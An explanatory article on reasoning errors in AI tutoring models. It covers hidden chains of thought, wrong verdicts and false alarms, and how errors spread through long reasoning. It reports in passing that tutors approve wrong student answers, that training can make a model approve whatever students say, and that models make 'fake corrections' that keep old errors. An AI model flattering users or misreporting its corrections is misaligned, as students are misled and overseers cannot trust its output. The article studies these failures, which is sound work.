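# Chain-of-thought errors in AI tutoring dialogues, and how flawed reasoning is detected and redirected

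## What a tutor model works out before it replies

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches by conversation. A student types in a problem or an attempted solution, and the program replies with a question, a hint or an explanation. Older programs, such as AutoTutor, needed people to write every teaching rule by hand. Most current ones run on a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can now build a fluent tutor from a single prompt, and that systems like Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes the tutor inside ChatGPT as offering step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers.

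Before replying, a tutor model usually does some written work that the student never sees, and it bases its reply on that work. If it solves the problem wrongly, it may "correct" a student who was right, and if it misjudges the cause of a student's mistake, it may explain something the student already knows.

### Chain of thought and hidden reasoning

The intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer are usually called a *chain of thought*. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) traces the technique to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, after which users began to prompt models for step-by-step solutions and got substantially better results on a range of reasoning tasks. The steps help because each new token depends on the text so far, including any intermediate results the model has written, as Aalto University's course text *Reasoning through problems* explains.

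At first users had to ask for the steps. Developers later trained models, called *reasoning models*, to write them unasked. In training, the model produces long chains and earns a reward when they lead to a successful outcome, which in mathematics mostly means a correct final answer. A chain with a bad step can therefore still earn the reward if the final answer is correct. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) covers two early examples, o1-preview and o1-mini, which already kept their reasoning hidden.

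According to OpenAI's current guide for developers, a reasoning model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. The developer pays for those tokens but still cannot read them, and can request only a summary. The blog post *What is reasoning* uses OpenAI's gpt-oss to show that the hidden reasoning is ordinary text between special markers, and that software diverts it into a separate stream.

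One reason to hide a tutor model's chain of thought from the student is that it contains the answer. It would also be hard to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in chains of thought complained that the chains were too long, repetitive and badly organised.

A chain of thought is not a transcript of the model's internal computation. According to Aalto University's text, a plausible explanation may not accurately describe what caused the answer. Researchers still disagree about how reliably these chains record a model's reasoning. Errors in the written steps are still worth finding because later steps and the reply build on them, but a chain without errors is only limited evidence that the model reached its reply for good reasons.

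### Two chains and four jobs

A tutoring conversation involves two chains of reasoning. The *tutor's chain* is the chain of thought that the tutor model writes before it replies. The *student's chain* is the sequence of steps in the student's solution, which the tutor has to judge. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, represent the student's chain as steps s₁ to s_N, ending with the final answer. They ask a model for a number between 0 and N, where 0 means the solution has no mistake and any other number gives the position of the first wrong step. They ignore later wrong steps because those often stem from the first.

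The tutor's chain has four jobs:

- solve the problem
- check the student's steps
- infer what caused the error
- choose what to say.

Daheim and colleagues cite research on effective tutors, who first reason about the error, then choose a teaching strategy, and only then respond. Many tutor models of the time went straight from the student's message to the reply, which can lead to mistakes. One test conversation was about how many bacon strips are needed for 14 customers who each order a plate with two eggs and twice as many bacon strips as eggs. The student counted 6 strips per plate instead of 4 and got 84 instead of 56. GPT-3.5, replying directly, told the student that there was a small mistake in the solution and then gave 84 as the corrected total.

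GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the remedy of splitting tutoring into stages is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) describes systems that work this way. Some verify the student's solution before writing a response, and others first classify the error and predict a strategy.

### A worked example

Take a problem of the same sort. A box has height 6, width 4 and a length twice its height. What is its volume? A student writes:

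1. 2 × length = 6
2. length = 3
3. volume = 6 × 4 × 3 = 72

The length should be 12 and the volume 6 × 4 × 12 = 288. A sound tutor's chain might run as follows.

The tutor model first solves the problem. The length is twice the height, so it is 2 × 6 = 12, and the volume is 6 × 4 × 12 = 288. The model then checks the student's work, which gives 72. Step 1 is wrong because it sets twice the length equal to 6, the height, when the problem makes the length twice the height. Steps 2 and 3 follow from step 1, the arithmetic is correct, and the student knows how to find a volume. Next, the model considers why the 2 is on the wrong side of the equation. Perhaps the student thinks the height is the longer side, or has the right picture and wrote the equation backwards. The steps don't show which. Finally, the model chooses a reply that doesn't mention 12 or 288. It will ask which side is longer,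 then have the student compare the answer with a length of 3. The answer will also help to separate the two causes.

The student would see only the reply, such as "You've multiplied the three sides correctly. Look at the problem again, though. Which is longer, the length or the height? Does your 3 fit with that?"

Four terms describe what a tutor model works out before it replies, and researchers often report results for one that do not apply to the others.

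*Detection* means deciding whether a chain contains an error at all. For the box, comparing 72 with 288 is enough, but comparing answers can fail because students sometimes reach a right answer by bad reasoning. If the box had been 2 units high, for example, a student who takes "twice" to mean "two more than" would have found the correct length, 4. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied real responses of this kind from the Eedi mathematics platform and found that models tend to miss the misconception when the answer is correct.

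*Localisation* means naming the first wrong step, which for the box is 2 × length = 6. A tutor that objects to the 72 or the length of 3 has detected the error without locating it. The box is a fair test of localisation because the error comes from misreading the question. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that models such as GPT-4o tended to flag such errors much later than the step where they occurred.

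*Diagnosis* means saying why the step is wrong. The cause might be a slip, a misreading or a *misconception*, which is a stable false belief that repeatedly produces the same kind of error. The student's first line is an example of the reversal error, a much-studied mistake. In the classic version, people write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this university." The correct equation is S = 6P, but people commonly write 6S = P. *How numbers help students solve physics problems* (2011) reports that first-year engineering students scored roughly 60% on it. Many of those who reversed the equation understood that there were more students than professors, but they read 6S as "six students" instead of six times the number of students.

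Another suspected cause is translating the sentence into symbols word by word, which may explain some cases. But *Student facility with ratio and proportion* (2015) describes students who reverse the equation whatever the word order, for reasons that are not well understood. Word order is also an unlikely cause of the error in the box problem, because copying "length", "twice" and "height" in sequence gives the correct equation. So a tutor can be certain which step is wrong and still have to guess why the student got it wrong.

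The student's mistake is harder to guess from the final answer alone. Another student might correctly find a length of 12, forget the width, and multiply 12 by 6, which also gives 72. Asking this student which side is longer would waste a turn.

*Redirection* means steering a faulty chain back towards a correct one. In the example, the tutor's question is an attempt to redirect the student's chain. The tutor's chain may also need redirecting. Suppose the model had also written 2 × length = 6 while solving the problem. It would have reached 72, which matched the student's answer, and congratulated the student. Redirecting the tutor's chain would mean getting the model to drop the misread line, and everything built on it, before it replies. The student cannot help with this, because they cannot see the chain and have no reason to doubt the praise.

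### OpenAI's tutoring prompts

Having a model work privately before it tutors dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Prompt Engineering*, a guide to writing instructions for GPT-4 and similar models, recommended giving the model time to "think". The guide compared this to a person who may not know 17 × 28 at once but can work it out. Its examples were about marking and tutoring.

In one example, a student has to find the first-year cost of a solar power installation as a function of its area, x square feet. Land costs $100 per square foot, panels cost $250 per square foot, and maintenance costs a flat $100,000 plus $10 per square foot. The correct total is 360x + 100,000, but the student wrote the maintenance term as 100x instead of 10x and got 450x + 100,000. When asked only whether the solution was correct, the model answered that it was. OpenAI then instructed the model to work out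 its own solution before judging the student's. This time it wrote 10x, got 360x + 100,000, and identified the maintenance term as the student's mistake.

The explanation given above for chains of thought in general probably applies here too. Under the first prompt, the model had to judge the student's solution before it had written a correct one to compare it with. OpenAI presented this as a single demonstration, without a success rate, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

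Solving first creates a new problem for a tutor, since the working gives away the answer. OpenAI's second prompt dealt with that through what the guide called an "inner monologue". It set out four steps:

1. Work out a solution without relying on the student's.
2. Compare the two solutions and decide whether the student's is correct.
3. If there is a mistake, decide on a hint that does not give away the answer.
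4. Give the student that hint.

The model had to put its work for the first three steps inside triple quotation marks so that a program could remove it and display only the hint. The guide also described a version with three separate queries. The first contains the problem but not the student's solution, so the student's attempt cannot bias the model's own.

The prompt has the model solve, check and choose a hint, but it leaves out one of the four jobs, which is to work out *why* the student went wrong. This omission matters a good deal for the box but hardly at all for the solar panels, where 100x in place of 10x looks like a slip.

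OpenAI's current guide, *Prompt engineering*, describes reasoning models as generating an internal chain of thought on their own, so developers no longer have to ask for one. The company now advises developers to give these models a clear goal without prescribing every intermediate step. As a result, developers less often write out the steps that a tutor model's chain of thought contains.

### Why a tutor is a special case

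Most uses of a chain of thought require correct reasoning that ends in a correct answer, but a tutor has to follow a student's incorrect reasoning accurately to work out where it leads. Models that are good at mathematics can be surprisingly bad at this.

Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models a problem and a student's flawed steps with the final answer removed, and told them to continue the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the test, produced the student's answer 22% of the time. In 70% of cases it corrected the mistake and produced the right answer instead. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the rate of matching the student's answer only to 26%. Llama 3.2, a far smaller model with 3 billion parameters, matched the student's answer 70% of the time after training on this task.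 The student solutions came from GPT-3.5, not children, so the percentages may not transfer to a classroom. Still, the results suggest that a model that is better at solving problems is not necessarily better at following a student's mistaken reasoning.

Models have the same difficulty when they must apply a misconception to a new question. *MalruleLib* (2026) tested whether models could predict the answer that a student with a particular wrong rule would give. They were right 56% of the time when the new question had the same form as the old one and 41% when the form changed. Seeing the student's steps raised accuracy only to 65% and 47%. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared what models said when playing a novice thinking aloud with what real learners said, and found the models' versions too coherent, wordy and confident.

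A tutor must also hold back some of what it has worked out. Adak and colleagues note that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often withholds it and asks a guiding question or points at a mistake. But the less a reply gives away, the harder it is to tell whether the reasoning behind it was right. "Have another look at the length" is a reasonable thing to tell the student with the box, and a model could produce it from the sound chain above or from a flawed one that had put the length at 8.

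## The kinds of reasoning error tutors make, and how often

Each of a tutor model's four jobs can go wrong. Take the box again, where the length is twice the height of 6 and the student wrote 2 × length = 6. Five kinds of reasoning error are possible:

- *Wrong solution.* The tutor's chain misreads the problem or miscalculates. For example, the model sets up 6 × 4 × 12 correctly but makes it 248 instead of 288.
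- *Wrong verdict.* The model accepts a false step or rejects a true one. It might accept 2 × length = 6, or reject another student's 24 × 12 = 288 because it expected to see 6 × 4 × 12. Flagging correct work as wrong is a *false alarm*.
- *Wrong location.* The model knows that the solution contains a mistake but blames the wrong step. It asks the student to recheck the multiplication in step 3, where 6 × 4 × 3 really is 72.
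- *Wrong cause.* The model picks out step 1 but misjudges why the student wrote it. It decides that the student doesn't know what "twice" means, and explains doubling.
- *Contradictory reply.* The tutor's chain finds both the 288 and the reversed equation, but the reply congratulates the student on 72.

One error often leads to another. For example, a model that calculates 248 when the correct answer is 288 will probably reject the correct answer. A model that blames step 3 for a mistake made elsewhere also misjudges that step, but this counts here as a wrong location because the model was right that the solution contained a mistake.

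A tutor's reply alone often doesn't show which reasoning error occurred. Most published studies examine only replies, so they can count errors more reliably than they can classify them.

### Faults of teaching

A tutor that tells the student the volume is 288 has reasoned correctly but taught poorly. The same is true of a tutor that asks too many questions. *DICE* (2026) describes a simulated lesson in which the tutor asked three more guiding questions before confirming an answer that was already right.

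Some teaching faults start with a reasoning error, and others don't. Liu, Li and colleagues give examples of both in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (2025), an evaluation of Socratic tutors, which teach mainly by asking questions. When a student correctly answered 2.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the student might be confused and began to go over the problem again, so the poor teaching followed from misjudging the answer. When another student said they were confused about reciprocals, DeepSeek-V3 judged the student correctly but didn't help, because it just asked for the reciprocal of *a*.

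The two kinds of fault need different remedies. A better check of the student's answer would have prevented Gemini's reply but not DeepSeek's.

### Correct answers in faulty dialogues

Benchmarks usually score a model on its final answers, which can hide errors made along the way. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) measured both the final answers and those errors. It used college algebra problems from Apprentice Tutors, an older type of tutoring program that generates problems along with correct solutions. Five OpenAI models first solved 110 of these problems on their own and got 85.5% right on average.

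People then played students, giving each model the same 30 problems and asking it to tutor them without revealing the answer. Two reviewers independently checked everything the models wrote in the 150 dialogues. The final answer was correct in 88.6% of the dialogues, but only 56.6% were free of errors. GPT-4o did best, with 75% of its dialogues entirely correct. The reviewers rated 90% of all the dialogues as high-quality tutoring, so some that were clear, encouraging and well paced still contained mistakes.

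The gap in accuracy between final answers and whole dialogues is large, but the ranking of the models is less certain because the reviewers disagreed. One found 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues fully correct, and the other found 15.

The reviewers also noted six cases of a correct final answer with mistakes in the steps before it. In four cases a model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected a correct answer from the student, and in three it flagged a correct step as wrong. Some of these false alarms were about form. A model might treat √4 and 2 as different numbers, or reject √4 + √3 because the expected answer was √3 + √4. These notes cover only a small part of the roughly 65 dialogues with an error, so they don't establish which kind of error is most common.

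### Wrong verdicts

Models are much better at confirming a right answer than at telling a student that an answer is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues measured this with GuideEval, a test they built from real conversations on a Socratic tutoring platform. They created wrong versions of some of the students' correct answers to compare a model's replies to both at the same point in a conversation. A clear and correct verdict scored 1, a correct but only implied verdict scored 0.5, and a wrong verdict scored 0. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human raters in at least 90% of cases.

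Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.95 on right answers and 0.48 on wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.87 and 0.43. These are not accuracy rates, because hinting at a mistake without naming it earns half credit. With a score of 0.48, Claude could have misjudged anywhere from 4% of the wrong answers, if it was vague about the rest, to 52%, if it was clear about the rest.

SocraticLM, a model trained specifically for Socratic tutoring, did worse under any interpretation of the scores, earning 0.14 on wrong answers. Even if every reply that earned any credit earned only 0.5, the model misjudged at least 72% of the wrong answers. *DICE* gives an example from a simulated lesson in which SocraticLM replied "That's correct!" to an arithmetic error.

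Vague replies are hard to classify. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives a sample dialogue in which the student says that the Pythagorean theorem can give the perimeter of any triangle from two of its sides. The tutor calls this "a great insight", then asks whether the theorem applies only to right triangles. The question suggests that the model had accounted for the restriction and that the praise was a politeness, but the student could easily conclude that the statement was true.

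Other approvals in the Socratic tutor evaluation were plainly wrong. In one problem, the correct divisor was 36, but the student answered 30. GPT-4.1 congratulated the student on finding the divisor and used 30 in the next step.

GLM-4-Plus made a stranger mistake after asking a student to solve −3n = −15 and m = n − 3. The student swapped the values, answering m = 5 and n = 2. The model replied "Very good!", then worked out that n = 5 and m = 2 and gave those values without withdrawing its praise. It had judged the answer before solving the problem, which OpenAI's solve-first prompt was designed to prevent.

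A model can also give up a correct verdict because the student insists on a wrong answer.

Tutors also raised false alarms about correct reasoning. When a student correctly worked out that someone who reads 128 pages in 4 days reads 32 a day, DeepSeek-V3 suggested thinking about it again. In a geometry dialogue, a student said it was definitely correct that if a line crosses two parallel lines and the two interior angles on the same side are equal, the line is perpendicular to both. Llama 3.3 called this "a bit misleading". The statement is true because those angles always add up to 180°, so if they are equal, each must be 90°.

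False alarms become a serious problem when a tutor looks for bad reasoning behind correct answers. In Imran and Bulathwela's study of such answers, a leading language model detected 84% of the misconceptions, while T5, an older and smaller model they had trained for the task, detected 57%. But even the leading model raised about four false alarms for every misconception it found.

False alarms can outnumber real cases even when a model's error rate is low. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 correct answers rest on bad reasoning. A model that catches 17 of them and wrongly flags 7% of the other 980 will raise about 69 false alarms, or about four for each real case it catches. A tutor that acted on every warning would mostly be questioning students who had understood.

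### Errors that students notice and errors that they don't

Giving the tutor model the correct solution should prevent many wrong solutions. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined this setup in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, using an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. Seventy students took a mock exam online, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on each answer after being given the question and the lecturers' solution.

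The researchers found errors in 167 of the 2,389 feedback texts (7%). They counted anything likely to confuse a first-semester student as an error, including a wrong German word. Of the 167 texts, 137 were feedback on incorrect answers. About 11% of the feedback on incorrect answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on correct answers.

GPT-4 sometimes misused the solution it was given. One task was to find how much more people spend on holidays for each extra euro of household income. The lecturers' solution was 30 cents, but in ten cases GPT-4 marked a student's answer of 0.3021 euros wrong. In another task, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children and explained the result wrongly in 30 feedback texts. A third task had a new data table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one, which caused errors in another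 34 feedback texts.

Herklotz and colleagues divided the errors by their likely effect on students. A student who wrote 0.3021 euros will probably notice that 30 cents is the same answer. This is frustrating but does limited harm unless the student was already unsure.

A false idea is harder to notice when it is explained fluently. In eight texts, for example, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as "low, medium, high"), with nominal ones, whose categories have none (such as eye colour). A student who is just learning the distinction is unlikely to spot the mistake and may remember it as fact. The researchers called the effect of such errors "silent".

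They judged for themselves which errors students would notice and didn't test this on the students. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful. That is a good result for a course that couldn't otherwise offer individual feedback, but weak evidence that the feedback was correct.

### Rates for 2026 models

Most of the models above date from 2023 to 2025. Newer ones rarely overlook a mistake altogether, but they are less reliable at pointing to it. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) had four commercial models continue existing tutoring conversations, then scored the replies with an automatic evaluator.

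| Model | Identified the mistake | Located the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% |

The gap of about 20 points for every model suggests that models now locate a mistake incorrectly more often than they miss it completely. The second column measures incorrect locations only indirectly, because a reply that deliberately leaves the student to find the faulty step might also lose marks there.

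AI tutors also still give wrong solutions. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), AI tutors prepared adults for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The tutors wrote the practice problems and answer keys, and students could click a button to disagree with an answer. Students disagreed most often with GPT-5.4 mini, on about 11% of the quantitative practice problems they answered.

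The 11% figure is the rate of student disputes, not confirmed errors. Students may have disputed correct answers and accepted wrong ones, so the true error rate could be lower or higher. But students tended to raise fewer disputes on quantitative problems with tutors whose practice problems experts preferred, which suggests that the disputes partly reflect real faults.

### Why published rates differ so much

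The lowest published figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The tutors found factual errors in 5 of its 3,617 draft messages, or about 0.14%. By comparison, 43% of the dialogues in *Beyond Final Answers* contained an error.

Part of the difference comes from counting messages in one case and whole dialogues in the other. If each message has a probability *p* of containing an error, and errors are independent of one another, the probability of at least one error in *n* messages is

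1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

LearnLM's error rate was 5 in 3,617 messages, or about 0.14%. At that rate, the probability of at least one error in 50 messages is about 7%. In Munich, 7% of feedback texts were faulty. By the same calculation, a student who received 34 texts, the average in that exam, had about a 92% chance of getting at least one with an error.

The formula gives only a rough estimate because errors are often not independent. Nearly two-fifths of the faulty texts in Munich came from two of the 38 tasks. In a conversation, a wrong solution at the start can cause errors in several later messages. When errors cluster like this, the probability that a conversation contains at least one is lower than the formula gives.

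Counting errors by dialogue rather than by message can't explain the whole difference. If each dialogue in *Beyond Final Answers* contained ten tutor messages, an error rate of about 5.5% per message would produce errors in 43% of the dialogues. That rate is still 40 times LearnLM's.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, tried GPT-4o on 30 school word problems and found an issue in 6. In one, the tutor gave a wrong answer. In the other five, it gave the right answer but didn't check that the student agreed, which is mainly a teaching fault. The error rate is 20% if all six count and 3% if only the wrong answer does. The researchers considered the risk of wrong feedback serious enough that they used a different tutor with built-in safeguards in their main study.

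| Study | Model | What the rate refers to | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4o | Dialogues with any error | 25% |
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-4o | Problems with any issue | 20% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | Practice answers that students disputed | about 11% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, with solutions | Feedback texts with any error | 7% |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM, with human supervision | Draft messages with a factual error | 0.14% |

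The conditions differed too. In Munich, GPT-4 had the lecturers' solutions, while the models in *Beyond Final Answers* had to solve the algebra themselves. LearnLM's 0.14% refers to drafts before the tutors edited them, so the editing didn't hide any errors. But human supervision probably helped LearnLM indirectly, because the tutors' corrections kept it from having to continue from its own uncorrected mistakes.

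The studies in the table also tested models from different generations, and none repeats an earlier study with newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than easier conditions. For a developer, the most useful figure is one measured on the same kind of problem and with the same information in the prompt as the developer's own tutor, over conversations of realistic length.

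### Errors that come from training

Some reasoning errors result from attempts to make a better tutor. A model trained on examples of students' mistakes so that it can recognise them may start making the same mistakes. In a 2024 paper, Sonkar and colleagues named this the "student data paradox", after finding that training on student dialogues damaged models' factual knowledge and reasoning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They first trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to solve at least 90% of a set of linear equations. They then trained each model on worked solutions that contained a single misconception, such as multiplying only the second term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 2x + 15 instead of 6x + 15.

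The models learned the misconception but also became worse at solving equations to which it didn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data, in some cases only one for every four faulty ones, largely restored their accuracy on those equations without removing the misconception.

Training on ten misconceptions at once caused no such loss, and the share of equations the models solved correctly rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model tell correct reasoning from incorrect, though they didn't test this. A model trained on only one misconception may be useful as a simulated student but would make a poor tutor.

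Training on tutoring dialogues can have a similar effect. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, on two existing sets of tutoring dialogues. The two resulting models scored 53.5% and 57.7% on problems with follow-up questions, while the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 76.1%.

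That version had received training that the other two never had, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. But Shi and colleagues also trained a model from the same starting point on 150,000 new tutoring dialogues mixed with 208,000 samples of general conversation and instructions, and it scored 77.5%. Training on tutoring data therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and the quality and mixture of the data seem to matter a lot.

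SocraticLM, a version of GLM-4-9B trained for Socratic teaching, may be another case. On GuideEval, it scored 0.14 for its replies to wrong answers, compared with 0.41 for GLM-4-9B, but it scored slightly higher for its replies to right answers, 0.91 compared with 0.85. This is what one would expect if the training had made the model more likely to approve whatever the student said.

Including the reasoning in the training data may help. In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on good tutoring replies alone, and its teaching strategies got worse. Training it on similar replies and the reasoning behind them improved it the most of the methods they tried in most of their comparisons.

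## How one wrong step spreads, and how right reasoning gets abandoned

An error in a chain of thought does little harm if no later step depends on it. Suppose a tutor model is finding the volume of the box with height 6, width 4 and length 12. It writes that the base has an area of 46 instead of 48, then ignores that figure and multiplies 6 × 4 × 12 to get the correct answer, 288. The error is an isolated slip. If the model instead multiplies 46 by the height, it gets 276. This is *derailment*, in which later steps build on an earlier error.

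Steps that follow an error can be correct in themselves. 46 × 6 is 276, so it isn't obvious whether that step counts as a second error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of how models reason about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses the earlier error to reach a conclusion, but not if it only restates the reasoning so far. Daheim and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only the first wrong step. The number of errors in a chain therefore depends on the rule used to count them.

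### The multiplication model and its limits

The simplest model of a long chain treats its steps as independent. If each step is right with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, this comes to about 0.67, so a model that gets 98% of its steps right would make a mistake in about a third of its 20-step chains.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length *H* that a model can manage with a success rate of *s*:

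*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

With 98% accuracy per step, a chain of reasoning can run for about 34 steps before its chance of success falls to one half. With 99% accuracy, it can run for about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of being right, whatever came before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very easy task. They gave models a list that matched common words to numbers, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived one at a time. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

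The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The score counted only whether a model updated the previous total correctly, so the drop in accuracy came from new mistakes rather than inherited ones. Models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, which is encouraging for tutors built on reasoning models.

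Errors can also cluster, which makes the formula's predicted success rate too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on long sequences of software requests. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 35% for a sequence of 20. The actual rate was 72.7%, although part of the gap comes from grading that didn't recheck every intermediate result.

In other cases the formula works well. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) used sets of ten linked questions about the quality of clinical trials. Based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single questions, the formula predicted that the model would get 89.35% of the sets completely right, and it got 88.99%. Developers can't know in advance how close the formula will be, so to be safe they have to measure accuracy on whole chains.

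### Where an error starts and where it shows

The student's error is in the first line for the box, 2 × length = 6, but it is easy to miss because the equation looks ordinary and uses the right numbers. The next line, length = 3, makes the error visible, because the length should be twice the height, not half of it. This fits Srivatsa and colleagues' finding that models flag misreadings several steps late.

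*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with a planted error. A chain of thought about a boy with type 1 diabetes makes an unsupported claim about the cause in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible statements about genes and immune cells. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is plainly wrong because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A method that checked each step against the ones before it blamed step 5.

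The gap between the two places tends to matter more in longer chains. Wang and colleagues also used an arithmetic puzzle with adjustable reasoning depth. The same step-by-step method scored 99% at finding the first error in the shallowest puzzles and 47% in the deepest. Their own method, which also checks whether each step supports the next, fell from 98% to 57%.

A person can sometimes trace an error back by hand. In a case study in *When the Chain Breaks*, a participant saw that the software had marked the final answer of a 97-step reasoning chain as "polluted" by an earlier error. She followed the marked links back to the step where the error began.

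The difference affects what a tutor should say. A student who changes the 3 to 12 because the tutor objected will get the right volume but may write the next equation backwards too.

### Chains that stay with an early mistake

In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a failed chain can be traced to one early mistake. They define a *thinking trap* as the earliest point where a model commits to something wrong that restricts the reasoning after it, such as a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification. Minor arithmetic slips don't count.

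The study collected 6,000 chains of thought from four models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, using 1,500 hard mathematics problems that at least one of the models had failed. Another model, GLM-4.7, received the correct answers and marked the trap in each chain. Two people checked 100 of the labels, with 93% agreement.

In a sample of 484 chains with wrong answers, 89% contained a trap. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. About 44% of the traps were in the first fifth of the chain. The 89% may be somewhat high because anyone who knows an answer is wrong can usually find an early step to blame. GLM-4.7 was also instructed to identify exactly one trap, though it could answer that there was none.

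After the trap, the model sometimes questioned the wrong assumption, checked its consequences or tried a different method, but still didn't drop the assumption. The researchers cut chains at these points and had the model write new endings. For the 20-billion-parameter model, 6.7% of the new endings were correct, compared with 17.5% when they cut the chain just before the predicted trap. They based a method for restarting chains on this result.

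The trap itself seems to hold the model back. Cutting before it also removes more text, which might help on its own, but in a separate test it made little difference whether the researchers cut chains a quarter or three-quarters of the way through. Most of the new endings were still wrong, as one would expect on problems this hard.

Models sometimes get out of a trap unaided, which contradicts the formula's other assumption. Chen and colleagues' final data set includes 591 chains on problems that three of the four models solved. A trap appears in 313 of these chains, but at most 200 can have a wrong answer, one for each problem. So in at least 113 chains, the model fell into a trap, got out of it and reached the correct answer.

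In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how one error leads to others. They used a language model to find the errors in each chain and score how likely each one was to have caused a later one. An error with no likely cause among the earlier errors is a root. A root and the errors it leads to form a tree, and a chain with several roots contains a forest.

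Errors spread far less on easy problems. Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 1.1 error trees with 2.1 errors in each on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors in each on AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. A tutor for school mathematics should be closer to the GSM8K result.

It also matters which error in a tree gets corrected. When Jiang and colleagues corrected an error further down, the errors above it kept producing new ones. Correcting the root slowed the growth a lot, even after the tree had formed.

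Reasoning models often solve a problem again after reaching an answer. Across five models and two sets of hard questions, later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in only about 1% to 8% of cases. They more often replaced a right solution with a wrong one. The share of right solutions lost this way is unclear because the published figures leave out the cases that were right both times.

Telling a model that it had made a mistake helped if the message came early. Jiang and colleagues inserted such a message into Qwen3-8B's chains of thought. While the model was still on its first solution, it truly corrected the mistake 67% of the time. In later solutions, it refused to correct the mistake 31% of the time and made a "fake correction" 64% of the time, changing the wording but still reasoning from the old error. For example, a tutor model might replace the wrong equation 2 × length =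 6 with the right one but still use the length of 3 that it got from the wrong one.

### Wrong assumptions that survive a clarification

An early mistake can do more damage in a conversation, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. But the user also has a chance to correct the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues as finding that models don't recover from a wrong turn in conversation.

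In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what remains of a wrong assumption after the user has cleared it up. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, not tutoring. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the polished tone of a board paper.

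Lin and colleagues gave the models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first, compared with 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. They acknowledge that models may simply be sensitive to the order of information, so this result alone doesn't prove that an old assumption caused the lower success rates.

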